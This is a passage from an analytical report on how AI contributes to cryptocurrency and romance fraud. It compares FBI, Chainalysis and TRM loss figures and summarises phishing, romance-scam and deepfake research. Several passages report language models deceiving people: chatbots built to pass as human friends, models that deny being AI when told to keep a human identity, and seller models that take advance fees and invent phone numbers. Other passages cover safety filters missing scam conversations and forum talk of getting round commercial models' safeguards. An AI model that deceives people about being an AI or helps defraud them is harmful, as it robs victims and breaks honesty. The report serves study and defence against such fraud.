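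| Losses involving cryptocurrency | $11.367 billion | $659 million or $742 million | 5.8 or 6.5 percent |

The last two rows have alternative figures because the FBI gives one pair in its section on AI and another in its section on cryptocurrency, without explaining the difference. With either pair, cryptocurrency was involved in at least 74 percent of the AI-related losses, compared with 54 percent of losses overall.

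Investment fraud made up 71 percent of the AI-related losses. Some better-known uses of AI accounted for very little. Businesses reported losing about $30 million to scams in which AI helped someone pose as an executive or supplier. Losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, sometimes with a cloned voice, came to a little over $5 million.

The FBI classes a complaint as AI-related if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". This broad definition would include a complaint about a fake AI trading bot, and perhaps one from a victim who asked ChatGPT whether a website was genuine. TRM's August survey separated out such research by victims, but the FBI does not describe doing so. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* described the $632 million in investment losses as "confirmed to be AI-assisted fraud", but a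 complaint can mention AI even if the scammer didn't use it.

A larger number of cases probably go uncounted because the victim never suspected AI. The FBI thinks so too, but its argument is weak. It notes that AI-related investment losses were $632 million, out of more than $8 billion in total, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The same gap would appear if victims always recognised AI but most scammers did not use it. Better evidence is that victims can rarely recognise AI-written text, and that the FBI describes scammers using AI to generate thousands of varied conversations.

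The average AI-related complaint to the FBI reported a loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the overall average of $20,700. Some of that gap arises because people who mention AI are far more likely to be reporting investment fraud, where losses are high with or without AI. Comparing complaints of the same type, which the FBI's figures allow, unlike the Chainalysis testimony, is therefore a better test of whether AI makes scams more lucrative.

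| Average loss per complaint, 2025 | Related to AI | All complaints of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Fake technical or customer support | $33,900 | $44,700 |

Among investment frauds the difference shrinks to about 22 percent, and in the other two types the AI-related complaints involve smaller losses. Most of the apparent doubling therefore comes from the mix of crimes. These averages don't show how AI affects a scam's total revenue, because a gang could use it to find more victims without taking more from each. But they suggest that Chainalysis's 4.5-fold gap would change a good deal if the company compared scams of the same type.

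People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 AI-related complaints with the FBI in 2025, but the FBI's tables for that age group mark AI as "not captured" for 2023 and 2024, so they don't give a growth rate. The 2026 report could provide the first one, though growing awareness of AI could inflate it, as it could TRM's.

Cryptocurrency fraud complaints to the FBI rose 21 percent from 2024 to 2025, and losses rose 22 percent, or roughly $2 billion. Crypto investment fraud alone accounted for 61,559 complaints, 48 percent more than in 2024, and $7.2 billion in losses, 25 percent more. Reported cryptocurrency losses to AI-related scams were $742 million in 2025. Even if there had been none in 2024, they would explain only a little over a third of the $2 billion increase. AI could account for more of it only through cases where the victim did not mention AI.

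### How 4 percent and 60 percent fit together

The four counts differ in what they add up and in how a case comes to be labelled AI.

| Who counts | Unit | What makes a case "AI" | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs, through Chainabuse | Reports from the public | The report concerns a scam that used generative AI | Misses AI that victims do not notice, and grows as awareness grows |
| Chainalysis, in the figures from Burns Koven | Scam operations | The scam paid a known AI vendor in cryptocurrency | Misses tools bought in other ways, and probably overstates what AI adds to revenue |
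| Chainalysis, in the estimate that Jakobson reported | Dollars sent to scam wallets | The scammer used AI for at least one of several tactics | Overstates the money that AI helped to steal |
| FBI | Complaints and reported losses | The complaint refers to AI | Misses AI that victims do not notice, and includes some scams that used none |

The FBI's 4 percent and Chainalysis's 60 percent both describe 2025, but Chainalysis published its estimate in May, so it can cover only the first months of the year. The two figures could both be correct even though they seem to conflict, as a hypothetical example shows.

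Suppose victims lose $100 million to cryptocurrency scams, and $60 million of it goes to gangs that use AI somewhere in their work. By Chainalysis's method, the AI share is 60 percent. Now suppose that every victim complains to the FBI, but those who mention AI account for only a tenth of the $60 million. The others saw nothing unusual, or dealt with workers who were not using AI. The FBI would record $6 million in AI-related losses, or 6 percent, which is about what it found for cryptocurrency in 2025. Its overall AI share was lower, at about 4 percent, because 46 percent of reported losses came from crimes that did not involve cryptocurrency, and AI's share of those was only about 2 percent.

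Most victims never file a complaint, and the FBI hears mainly from Americans, while Chainalysis tracks payments worldwide. These differences could raise or lower the FBI's share.

The example does not show that either number is accurate. It assumes that a tenth of the money comes from victims who mention AI, but this is a guess, and neither organisation has published a measurement of it. They could measure it together by matching IC3's details of victims' payments with Chainalysis's data on which scams have paid AI vendors. This would show how often the victims of those scams mention AI in their complaints.

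Even a measurement like that would not show how much money AI added. Of the $60 million in the example, the gangs might have collected $50 million without AI, by typing the messages and hiring people to appear on video calls. AI would then be responsible for $10 million, or 10 percent of all the money lost. Neither Chainalysis nor the FBI tries to estimate that share.

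## How language models write to victims and keep them talking

Unlike counts of complaints and payments, experiments can show some of what AI adds to a fraud. Researchers can give a person and a large language model the same task, such as writing an email or befriending a stranger, and compare how people respond. These experiments cover the early steps of a text-based fraud better than the final request for money, because researchers cannot ethically take anyone's savings.

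The best evidence on that final request, and on how scammers use language models, comes from people who have worked in scam compounds. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

In one Myanmar operation, about 260 of the 300 or so staff (87 percent) made first contact with victims and built up their trust. The other 40 or so took the money, laundered it and ran the business. Gressel and colleagues treat the 87 percent as typical of the trade, although it comes from a single operation. Even if the share varies a good deal elsewhere, most of the labour in this kind of fraud is typing, which a language model might take over.

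### Gathering facts about the target

A romance scammer usually learns about a victim by asking. One survivor of a compound in Myawaddy, Myanmar, told Gressel and colleagues that workers had to find out each person's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations. The team then decided whether to continue. Workers dropped people who had little money, replied rarely or kept raising doubts, because building trust takes weeks and they did not want to waste that time on someone who would never pay.

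Research before the first message matters more in phishing, where a message tricks someone into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues researched four people by hand. The research took about 23 minutes per person, and writing the email took another 10. At that speed, a scammer could reach about 14 people in an eight-hour day.

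Heiding and colleagues then built a tool in which a language model searched the web, usually read two to five sources about each person, and compiled a profile of their work, interests and colleagues. The profile was accurate and useful in 88 percent of cases. In 8 percent the tool found the right person but little information, and in 4 percent it described somebody else. A human checking the profiles would mainly look for these mistaken identities.

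The 88 percent figure probably overstates how well such a tool would work on the general public. The participants gave the researchers their university and field of study, which helped the tool distinguish them from people with the same name. University staff and students also tend to have a lot of information about their work online. A retired bus driver with one private social media account would be harder to profile.

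A later experiment, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), started with only email addresses. The researchers used them as search queries and collected whatever personal information turned up. According to Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026), the addresses belonged to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, and the searches found details such as their professional background, interests and affiliations. A work address often contains a surname and the employer's name, so it is a better starting point than a random phone number.

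There is less evidence that crypto scammers do this kind of research. TRM Labs writes that scammers can use AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a series of tasks with little supervision, to collect a target's job, location, recent purchases and social media posts, but it does not describe a case in which they did. A scam compound that sends thousands of "wrong number" texts may not need this research, since the people who reply will give these details themselves.

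### The opening message

Workers in scam compounds used to send opening lines from a script. Some now use a language model to write many versions of the same greeting. Gressel and colleagues class this as an emerging practice, found in fewer than 35 percent of the interviews that covered AI. Nobody seems to have measured whether the new greetings draw more replies. Most experiments on opening messages use phishing emails, because clicks on a link are easy to count.

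Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and emails around universities, offering each of them $5. The participants expected targeted marketing emails. They did not know that the emails would imitate phishing or that the researchers would record who clicked. The researchers divided them at random into four groups of about 25:

- The control group received an ordinary spam email, adapted until it got past spam filters.
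- One group received an email by human experts, who wrote a single message for the whole group inviting students of any subject to apply for research work.
- One group received individual emails that the AI tool researched, wrote and sent by itself.
- One group received emails from the same tool, but a person could correct the profile or the text first.

An earlier experiment, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), had made a similar comparison using GPT-4 and reported a range for each type of email.

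| Who wrote the email | Clicks in 2023 | Clicks in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam (control) | 19–28 percent | 12 percent |
| Humans using a method for writing persuasive emails | 69–79 percent | 54 percent |
| Language model alone | 30–44 percent | 54 percent |
| Language model with human help | 43–81 percent | 56 percent |

The emails and participants differed between the two years, so the figures are best compared within each column. In 2023, people clicked on the model's emails about half as often as on those designed by humans, but in 2024 they clicked on both equally often. Human help added almost nothing in 2024. The researchers changed the text of 48 percent of the emails in the last group, usually by only a word or two. That group's click rate was two percentage points higher than the rate for the model alone, a difference of less than one person.

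The 2024 result is imprecise because each group had only about 25 people, so 54 percent means 13 or 14 clicks. The model's true click rate could be 20 points above or below the experts' rate, and an experiment this small could easily miss the difference. The gap between 54 percent and the control group's 12 percent is large enough that it is probably not due to chance.

The comparison also favored the model, because the model tailored each email while the experts wrote one for everybody. An expert who spent half an hour on each person might have done better, but few scammers could spend that much time on a stranger, so the comparison is close to the choice they would face. About 40 percent of the people who explained their reaction to the model's emails said the personal details had made them trust the message, compared with about 20 percent for the experts' email and none for the spam.

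*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the experiment and reports the same click rates. The models it tested are now old, but larger trials have supported both of its main findings. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether models can match human writers, using several email templates and about 9,000 employees of an educational organisation. The emails imitated lateral phishing, in which an attacker uses one person's account to target colleagues. The model-written emails were as effective as the human-written ones, and sometimes more so.

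Czybik and colleagues' experiment on personal details had about 76 times as many participants as Heiding's. Phishing Tackle, a security company, reports that people clicked on tailored messages nearly three times as often as generic ones. It adds that attackers used to reserve tailored messages mostly for finance directors and system administrators because they took more work. A model can write one for every employee at almost no cost. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, recommends that organisations assume personalised phishing will compromise some accounts and contain the damage.

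The clicks in Heiding's experiment don't show how many participants would have lost money. Those who clicked arrived at a survey, but in a real fraud they would still have had to enter a password or send money. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) avoided testing emails on the people they targeted, citing serious ethical concerns, and instead showed emails to volunteers and asked how suspicious they seemed. This is safer, but people asked to judge an email will read it more carefully than people clearing an inbox.

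### Translation

A gang that wanted to defraud Italians once had to find workers who wrote good Italian or put up with clumsy machine translation. Now a worker can write a rough message in another language and have a model turn it into fluent Italian. Gressel and colleagues asked about AI in 34 interviews from late 2024 onwards, and all 34 insiders described using ChatGPT in their daily work. They routinely used it to polish the tone of drafts, suggest replies and translate. The languages included Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. Managers feared surveillance by the Chinese government, so they told workers to avoid Chinese models.

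Scammers also described a translation tool to C4ADS. TRM Labs found one example of scammers "likely using an LLM" to write in both simplified Chinese and English. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Eric Huber, who leads work on disrupting criminals at TD Bank, showed translation software that lets a scam worker who speaks one or two languages talk to a victim in another. SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026) describes his talk.

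Translation is the best-documented use of language models in scam compounds. It removes the need to recruit people who speak each victim's language, one of the constraints TRM listed in its argument about AI. A manager can reassign workers to victims in another country without retraining. The workers still decide what to say, but they often can't check the translation because they don't read the language.

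### Weeks of conversation

Building trust takes the most work. Before language models, workers followed a playbook that supplied the dialogue, a false identity and answers to common objections. One survivor remembered mostly copying and pasting, and being trained to give the target "emotional value". Another played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The gang chose that job because it suggested she had her own money and because most men would not ask much about it.

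Each worker ran dozens of conversations at once and had to remember what every victim had said. Now workers paste a victim's latest messages, or the whole conversation, into ChatGPT and ask for a reply. Huber demonstrated a more specialised program that drafts replies to fit a profile of the victim and a description of the false identity. A dashboard tracks each victim from first message to final payment, much like sales software.

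Keeping up a conversation for weeks without a worker is harder, partly because a language model does not retain earlier conversations. A program has to send it the relevant text again each time, and the model can take in only a limited amount. Gressel and colleagues dealt with this by having a model summarise each day's chat. Every morning, their program gave the model its false identity, a plan for the day, all the earlier summaries and the last 20 messages. If someone mentioned on Monday that their sister had an exam on Thursday, the model could ask about it on Friday, as long as the summary included it.

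The program also had to text like a person. It split long replies into short messages, waited before sending them, made small mistakes, went offline at night and restarted the conversation after a long silence if the other person seemed open to it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the messages, and GPT-4o handled the summaries and other background tasks.

Gressel and colleagues then compared the program with human partners. For seven days, 22 participants each chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, one human and one AI, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The participants had signed up for a study of how people form relationships online and believed both partners were human. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training in scammers' methods. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, a stand-in for the fake trading platform a scammer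 would recommend.

Participants trusted the AI partner more than the human one. If they trusted both equally, a difference this large in overall trust scores would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The difference was clearest for emotional trust and the sense of connection. The AI also scored higher on reliability and on a scale designed for online trust, but those differences could more easily be due to chance. Forty-six percent of participants installed the app the AI recommended, compared with 18 percent for the app the human recommended.

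The difference in installations is weaker evidence than the difference in trust. Of the 22 participants, ten installed the AI's app and four installed the human's. That difference would be significant at the usual 5 percent level in an exact test for paired answers only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the humans recommended a puzzle game, each with a different excuse, so some participants may have preferred the productivity app itself.

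Even the trust result does not show that a model is better than a real scammer. Gressel and colleagues point out that their human partners lacked the months of practice and the fear of punishment that compound workers have. The human partners also had other duties at work, whereas the program could answer at almost any time of day. Participants sent between 70 and 80 percent of their messages to the AI partner, and one called it "a very good listener". Some of the AI's advantage may have come from its availability, which a compound can also provide by making people work long shifts.

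Participants sometimes suspected the AI, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human. It once forgot a participant's name and recovered by apologising for being forgetful. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, which may be right. But guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so the chats must have contained clues that people could use once they knew to look for them. A warning during the week might have helped participants notice them.

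The experiment also leaves out the beginning and end of a real scam. The participants had agreed to talk every day, so the experiment does not show how many strangers would have ignored the first message. It lasted only a week, while some of these frauds last months, and installing a free app is very different from sending a stranger your savings. The experiment does show that a model from early 2025 could pass as a friend for a week and win at least as much trust as an ordinary person with some training.

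### The request for money

In the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, senior specialists usually asked for the money, rather than the worker who had befriended the victim. They took over once the victim seemed ready, brought the victim onto the fake platform, allowed a small withdrawal of profit, and then pressed for larger deposits. If the victim hesitated, the specialists had to work out why and respond at once. Insiders consistently said this stage was too important to leave to software, since a single mistake could waste weeks of work.

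Other frauds involve much smaller sums, and models can already make that kind of request. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested ten models on a common marketplace scam, in which a seller offers free furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Each model had instructions to get a buyer to send $70, or half at first if the buyer hesitated, but the instructions never mentioned a scam. The same model played the buyer in a separate chat, with one of four personalities. In 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61 percent), the buyer paid before receiving anything.

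| Type of buyer | What the buyer wanted before paying | Paid in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | An account to pay | 89 percent |
| Progressive | Consistent terms and a delivery date | 87 percent |
| Cautious | Some reassurance, such as paying half on delivery | 92 percent |
| Guarded | Proof of a real person who could be found again | 21 percent |

These percentages leave out conversations in which the model refused to act as the seller or warned the buyer. They should not be read as rates for human victims, because Squire instructed the buyer models to want the furniture, told them what would persuade them to pay, and mentioned a simulation. Each model also played both sides, so a high score could mean a persuasive seller or a gullible buyer. The results are more useful for showing what the sellers would do. When the guarded buyer asked for proof of identity, Moonshot's Kimi K3 made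 up a phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16.

Several models, however, protected the buyer. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused every time, and Meta's Muse Spark often broke off to warn the buyer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rarely refused, but it usually agreed to let the buyer pay on delivery, which prevented the theft. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Squire could read it in most conversations. In 472 cases, the seller treated the exchange as a possible scam in its reasoning or messages. It took the money anyway in 133 of them, sometimes after reasoning that it did intend to deliver the furniture.

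A scammer would probably let a model ask for a delivery fee but not for someone's savings because the savings are worth much more. Losing a $70 payment to a clumsy reply hardly matters if the scammer can start another conversation immediately. Victims of romance-baiting scams often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, so it makes sense to pay a specialist to handle the last few conversations even if a model could do it almost as well.

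### What AI companies can see and stop

Companies that run language models can look for scammers among their own customers. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*, published in September 2026, reports that Anthropic found scammers had used AI to create whole dating apps and the fake users on them. More than 4,700 AI personas had interacted with about 25,000 people.

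Unlike a compound worker who pastes text into ChatGPT, these scammers controlled the app and could fill it with invented people. If a human worker can manage 30 conversations at a time, talking to 25,000 people at once would take more than 800 workers. The conversations presumably did not all happen at the same time, so fewer workers would have been needed. People who talked to a fake persona also did not necessarily lose money. Still, the case suggests that scammers now use models for more than help with individual replies.

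Automatic filters have trouble with romance scams because most of the messages are harmless when read individually. Gressel and colleagues had a model generate 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations and ran them through safety filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google. The conversations stopped before any request for money. Meta's filter flagged 98 percent of conversations from tax scams, which contain obvious threats, but none of the three filters correctly identified a romance scam. OpenAI's flagged 19 percent of the romance conversations, all for the wrong reason, and in one case labeled friendly teasing as harassment.

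Gressel and colleagues suggest checking how a whole conversation develops, for example whether someone becomes intimate very quickly and then brings up an investment. That should work better than checking single messages, but an AI company may see only part of the conversation. If a specialist takes over before anyone mentions money, the company's records will contain weeks of friendly chat and no sign of a theft. The messaging app's operator can read more of the conversation, unless encryption prevents it.

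Asking the other person whether they are an AI did not help either. Gressel and colleagues instructed models from 2024 and 2025, made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to maintain a human identity, then asked five versions of the question, 20 times each. None of the models admitted to being an AI. Newer models may behave differently.

The evidence on whether newer models refuse to help with scams is mixed. Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026), in *Cheap Date?*, simulated romance scams with AI agents and found that the safeguards of the most advanced models worked. Squire tested a different scam and found that recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic would take a delivery fee from trusting buyers. One possible reason is that Squire's instructions described something close to an ordinary sale, while an agent running a whole romance scam has more chances to recognise the fraud.

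Refusals matter less when a human runs the scam, because the worker can ask a model for harmless-looking help, such as translating "I hope you slept well." To stop the worker, a company would have to notice that the same account was sending affectionate messages to dozens of people, and close it.

Scammers who want a model to run the whole conversation can also operate one themselves, where no company can close the account. Francis, Bright and Gallacher found that very small models could not run a romance scam alone, but medium-sized open models could, and their safeguards did not prevent it. This capability may be recent. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied a database of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. Users complained that ways around commercial models' safeguards typically stopped working within days,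 and that open models were slower and much less useful. Most of those posts date from before 2026, and open models have improved a good deal since.

### Whether models replace compound workers

TRM's August survey treats the replacement of trafficked workers as something that has yet to happen, but its chapter on scams says that conversations with victims "have moved from scripted human operators to AI chat", which adapts to each victim and keeps a profile of them for weeks. Both can be true if a model writes most of the messages while a worker still chooses, pastes and sends them. But TRM Labs gives no figure or example to support the claim about AI chat, and a reader could easily take the claim to mean that the workers have gone.

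The evidence from inside compounds mostly shows models helping workers. Gressel and colleagues heard of attempts to automate first contact, and of trials in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once. They heard of no operation that had automated the whole trust-building stage. Huber told the Black Hat audience that the tools do not automate the scam but "help some poor person do the scamming". Gressel and Huber drew on different sources, which makes their agreement more convincing, although Gressel's interviews end in 2025.

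A model that helps workers can still reduce the number a gang needs. Suppose a compound has 260 people chatting with victims, each able to manage 30 conversations. If a model lets each worker manage 60, the gang could keep the same number of victims with 130 workers, or keep all 260 and double the number of victims. Either choice would fit TRM's description of AI removing a limit on labour, but they would affect the victims and the people held in the compound very differently. The studies do not show which is more common.

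Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper for scam compounds than paying for a commercial model by the message. Francis, Bright and Gallacher now estimate that a medium-sized open model would cut the cost of a romance scam by more than 90 percent compared with human labour. If that holds outside a simulation, cost is no longer much of an obstacle to replacing workers with models. Compounds would still need people to set up and maintain the system, and they already have many workers who cannot leave.

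Victims may also be getting harder to fool. On the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, people who ran romance scams and sold fake sexual chats had tried letting a model answer by itself. One warned that such bots were "easy to spot" when asked a complicated question. Others thought so much automated chat had made targets suspicious and human attention more valuable. One advised a seller who had a real woman working with him to charge more and to send customers who complained to cheaper human chatters in the Philippines.

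That is hard to reconcile with Gressel's experiment, in which most participants accepted the AI as human. The forum users may have had worse software, since Gressel's team put a lot of work into making its program text like a person. Their customers may also have been more suspicious than volunteers in a university study. Hughes and colleagues studied small-time criminals rather than organised syndicates, so we can learn little from their findings about what a well-funded compound could build.

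Police pressure gives gangs a reason besides cost to automate. A compound with hundreds of captive workers is hard to hide, and a raid can close it. A gang that used models could spread a few operators across several countries. Gressel and colleagues think this pressure, along with falling prices, makes full automation inevitable. That seems likely for first contact and the early weeks of conversation. The argument is weaker for the final request, as they acknowledge, because the sums are large and the specialists who handle it are a small part of the workforce.

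Automation might also come mainly from new gangs. The fake dating apps are closer to full automation than anything insiders described in the compounds, and a group starting one has no workforce to replace. Total employment in the compounds could then stay the same for some time while a growing share of fraud happened elsewhere.

Police could help settle the question with evidence they already collect when they raid compounds, where they can count the workers and examine the phones. If the number of active conversations per worker has risen sharply since 2023, models are doing more of the work. Round-the-clock replies to victims from phones assigned to nobody would suggest that models had begun to replace workers.

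## How faces, voices and identity documents are faked

People who have only messaged someone often want to see them on video before sending money. Crypto exchanges ask new customers for a photo of an identity document and evidence that its owner is in front of the camera. Scammers use AI-generated faces and voices to pass both checks and to fake celebrity endorsements of their schemes.

### Recorded deepfakes, live face swaps and cloned voices

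To make a recorded deepfake, someone takes footage of a real person and uses software to change the person's words and mouth movements. Celebrities are the easiest subjects because hours of interviews with them are online. The maker finishes the video before anyone sees it, so they can redo bad takes. They can show the result to any number of people, but the video can't respond to their questions.

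In a live face swap, software replaces a person's face with another one during a video call. The software needs pictures of the face to copy, and the scammer needs someone on camera for the whole call. Voice cloning imitates a particular person's speech. TRM Labs writes that a few seconds of video or audio are now enough to copy a face or voice, so anyone who has posted a short clip of themselves could be copied.

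| Kind of fake | What the scammer needs | Frauds it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded deepfake | Footage of a well-known person | Fake giveaways, advertisements for fake investments |
| Live face swap | Pictures of a face, and someone to perform on camera | Romance and investment scams, calls from a false executive, identity checks |
| Cloned voice | A short recording of the person speaking | Calls from a "relative" in trouble, sound for a faked video call |

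In February 2024, a multinational company in Hong Kong reportedly lost millions of dollars after an employee joined a video call with scammers who had faked the appearance of its executives. Scammers also target ordinary people, and in a version that TRM says is most common in Asia, the caller looks or sounds like a friend and asks for a favour or recommends an investment that has supposedly made them money.

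### The fake giveaway

Before deepfakes, scammers who ran giveaways on hijacked YouTube channels streamed a real interview with Elon Musk or another figure popular with crypto investors. They placed an advertisement for the scam website around the video and relied on viewers to assume that the celebrity was behind it. Since at least mid-2024, according to TRM Labs, scammers have used deepfakes in which the celebrity appears to promote the website and promise to double people's money.

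Scammers can persuade many people at the same time with one recording. During the June 2024 Musk stream, several victims paid the same address within about 20 minutes. The scammers sent most of the money to a few large exchanges, chiefly MEXC, and small amounts to two darknet markets. TRM traced $5 million or more to them from March 2024 to January 2025, an average of about $450,000 a month.

It is unclear how much of the $5 million came from deepfakes. The period starts a few months before mid-2024, so some of the money may have come from streams of genuine interviews. Giveaways took little labour before AI, since a looped interview reached every viewer. A deepfake probably makes the offer more convincing, but it saves a scammer far less work than a language model does in a romance scam.

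Scammers often time these streams to a live event, when many people are looking for the real broadcast. According to *Fake Trump Bitcoin Giveaway Streams Are Everywhere* (Puri, 2026), a fake Donald Trump stream drew an estimated 200,000 viewers during the Super Bowl. When Tesla presented a "flying" Roadster in Texas on 15 October 2026, scammers ran a fake stream of the event with a deepfake Musk, a QR code and a promise to double any cryptocurrency viewers sent.

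*Consumer Protection Tuesday*, a blog post by the US exchange Coinbase, reports that the fake Tesla stream had an audience of more than 500,000. In about two hours, hundreds of Coinbase customers tried to pay the scammers. The company says its automated defences stopped about 91 percent of the money, or $4.7 million.

Colliander (2026) points out in *Falsk Musk lovade dubbla pengarna* that Coinbase has not said how much money still got through. Coinbase's percentages imply that customers tried to send nearly $5.2 million and that about $460,000 got through. The $460,000 is about what the 2024 scammers took in an average month, and it leaves out viewers who paid from other exchanges or their own wallets. If "hundreds" of customers means 500, they were one in every thousand viewers and tried to send an average of about $10,000 each.

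Coinbase's defences checked the payments, so they did not need to detect the deepfake. CyberSec24's *Fake Elon Musk Livestream Pushes $4.7 Million Crypto Scam* (2026) lists the warning signs: a promise to multiply cryptocurrency, pressure tied to a live event, and payments to newly created addresses. The customers had logged in and approved the payments themselves, so a system designed to detect intruders would not have flagged them.

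When a payment looked risky, Coinbase's software opened a chat with the customer, asked about the payment and explained how such scams work, according to InternetUA's *ШІ-захист Coinbase заблокував переказ $4,7 млн шахраям із дипфейком Ілона Маска* (2026). Coinbase's specialists said the software's training data had not included this kind of giveaway. The same approach should work against a stream that shows a genuine interview, and it will keep working as deepfakes improve. Its value also depends on how many legitimate payments it delays.

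### Video calls and the people hired for them

TRM Labs saw what was probably a live face swap during a video call with a suspected pig-butchering scammer. The person's unnatural-looking hairline made TRM suspicious, and AI detection tools supported the suspicion. TRM found that this scam and related ones had received at least $60 million, mostly on the Ethereum blockchain.

The $60 million covers a whole group of scams, but TRM describes only one call. Victims may have paid for other reasons, and some may never have had a video call. TRM has also traced payments from pig-butchering scams to sellers of deepfake services. These payments are better evidence that gangs use the technology regularly, although they don't show how often a face swap persuades someone to pay.

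The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) examined 17 face-swap tools and found that many were imperfect, but some could impersonate a person convincingly in real time. A scammer does not need much technical skill to use the better ones. beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World* describes a journalist's test of one product, Haotian AI. It was probably based on free, open-source tools, and the investigation concluded that customers were really paying for the technical support.

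Gangs still hire people to appear on camera. TRM Labs found women in Cambodia advertising on Telegram as "real face models" and "AI models". A real face model appears as herself. An AI model is also a real woman, but she uses a face swap to look more attractive or to resemble a particular person, such as the one in photos the victim has already seen.

Recruitment advertisements describe around a hundred live video calls a day, according to Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED. Over a ten-hour shift, that would leave six minutes per call. The hired model therefore probably appears just long enough to convince the victim that the person in the messages exists, while other workers do most of the messaging.

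Frank on Fraud's *Scam Models For Solo Pig Butchering Operators Available* reports that human models have charged scam bosses as much as $6,000 a month, and describes a service that rents real women by subscription to scammers who work alone. TRM Labs found one vendor selling a face model for a single operator for about $500 and a one-year deepfake package for about $3,000. At $6,000 a month, a human model would cost $72,000 a year, 24 times the price of the deepfake package.

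The comparison overstates the software's savings, because someone still has to perform behind the false face. The software saves money because that person can be almost anyone, including a worker the compound already holds. If gangs keep paying for real faces anyway, the software probably isn't good enough for every call. TRM suggests that gangs also use real people because victims increasingly know about deepfakes, and a real person can reassure them.

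TRM's August survey says that gangs "increasingly" use face swaps and cloned voices for video calls that once needed a human stand-in. It gives no figure for this, and the advertisements show that stand-ins were still in demand in 2026. Deepfake detection is therefore of limited help to victims, because even a perfect detector would report a human stand-in's face as genuine.

### Posing as companies and officials

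Chainalysis reported that impersonation scams grew by more than 1,400 percent from 2024 to 2025. Burns Koven gave the figure to the Senate in a sentence about scam inflows, so it probably measures money received. According to the longer Chainalysis article in Asia Times, the average payment to these scams rose by more than 600 percent.

If both figures are close to the true increases, the number of payments only about doubled (15 divided by 7 is 2.1), and most of the growth came from larger payments. If AI had mainly let scammers reach more people, we would expect the number of payments to have risen most.

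Retellings often attribute the whole increase to AI. OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, blames AI tools in its AI-generated summary for "a 1,400% surge in cases and $14 billion in crypto losses". The $14 billion was Chainalysis's figure for all crypto scams that year, including those with no known link to AI. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* argues that this kind of growth happens when "fewer people are running it with better tools", but the figures it cites don't show how many people ran the scams.

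The examples Chainalysis chose point to other explanations. In December 2025, prosecutors in Brooklyn charged a 23-year-old man over a scheme that took nearly $16 million from Coinbase customers. The scammers allegedly posed as the exchange's support staff, warned customers that someone had broken into their accounts, and told them to move their money to a "secure" wallet that the scammers controlled. They knew whom to call because a bribery scheme had exposed the data of nearly 70,000 customers. Asia Times mentions no use of AI in the case.

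A scheme like this fits the rise in average payments well, because its targets already owned cryptocurrency and the caller's story gave them a reason to move everything they had. The 1,400 percent figure comes without a dollar amount for 2024. If that amount was small, a few schemes of this size could account for much of the growth.

Chainalysis's other main example is the 2025 campaign involving E-ZPass, an electronic road toll system. Millions of Americans received texts about an unpaid toll, with a link to a fake website. A Chinese-speaking group known as Darcula or the Smishing Triad ran the campaign, using ready-made website templates. Neither Burns Koven nor Asia Times describes AI as part of it. A toll reminder can be the same for everyone, so the group mainly needed phone numbers, a way to send texts in bulk, and websites that looked official.

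However, the campaign does not explain growth in crypto payments well. Gary Warner, a researcher at the security company DarkTower, told Chainalysis that scammers send such texts to load victims' credit cards onto phones. Other people then use the phones to buy luxury goods and electronics for resale. The scammers pay for their tools in cryptocurrency and often convert their profits into it, but the victims lose money through their cards. A count of victims' crypto payments would therefore miss most of these losses.

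News coverage has blurred this distinction. Garcia (2026), in *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing*, writes that the people behind the toll texts are "using crypto to steal a record $17 billion". That figure is Chainalysis's projection for all crypto scams in 2025, and fake toll reminders can only have been a small part of it.

AI may still have contributed to other impersonation scams. The Haotian AI investigation found that the software's makers demonstrate using it to impersonate at least one US police department. A fake police officer on a video call could plausibly persuade someone to send more money than a text message would, which would fit the rise in average payments. But Chainalysis does not separate impersonation scams that used AI from the rest, so the 1,400 percent figure can't show how much of the growth AI caused.

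### False identities at exchanges

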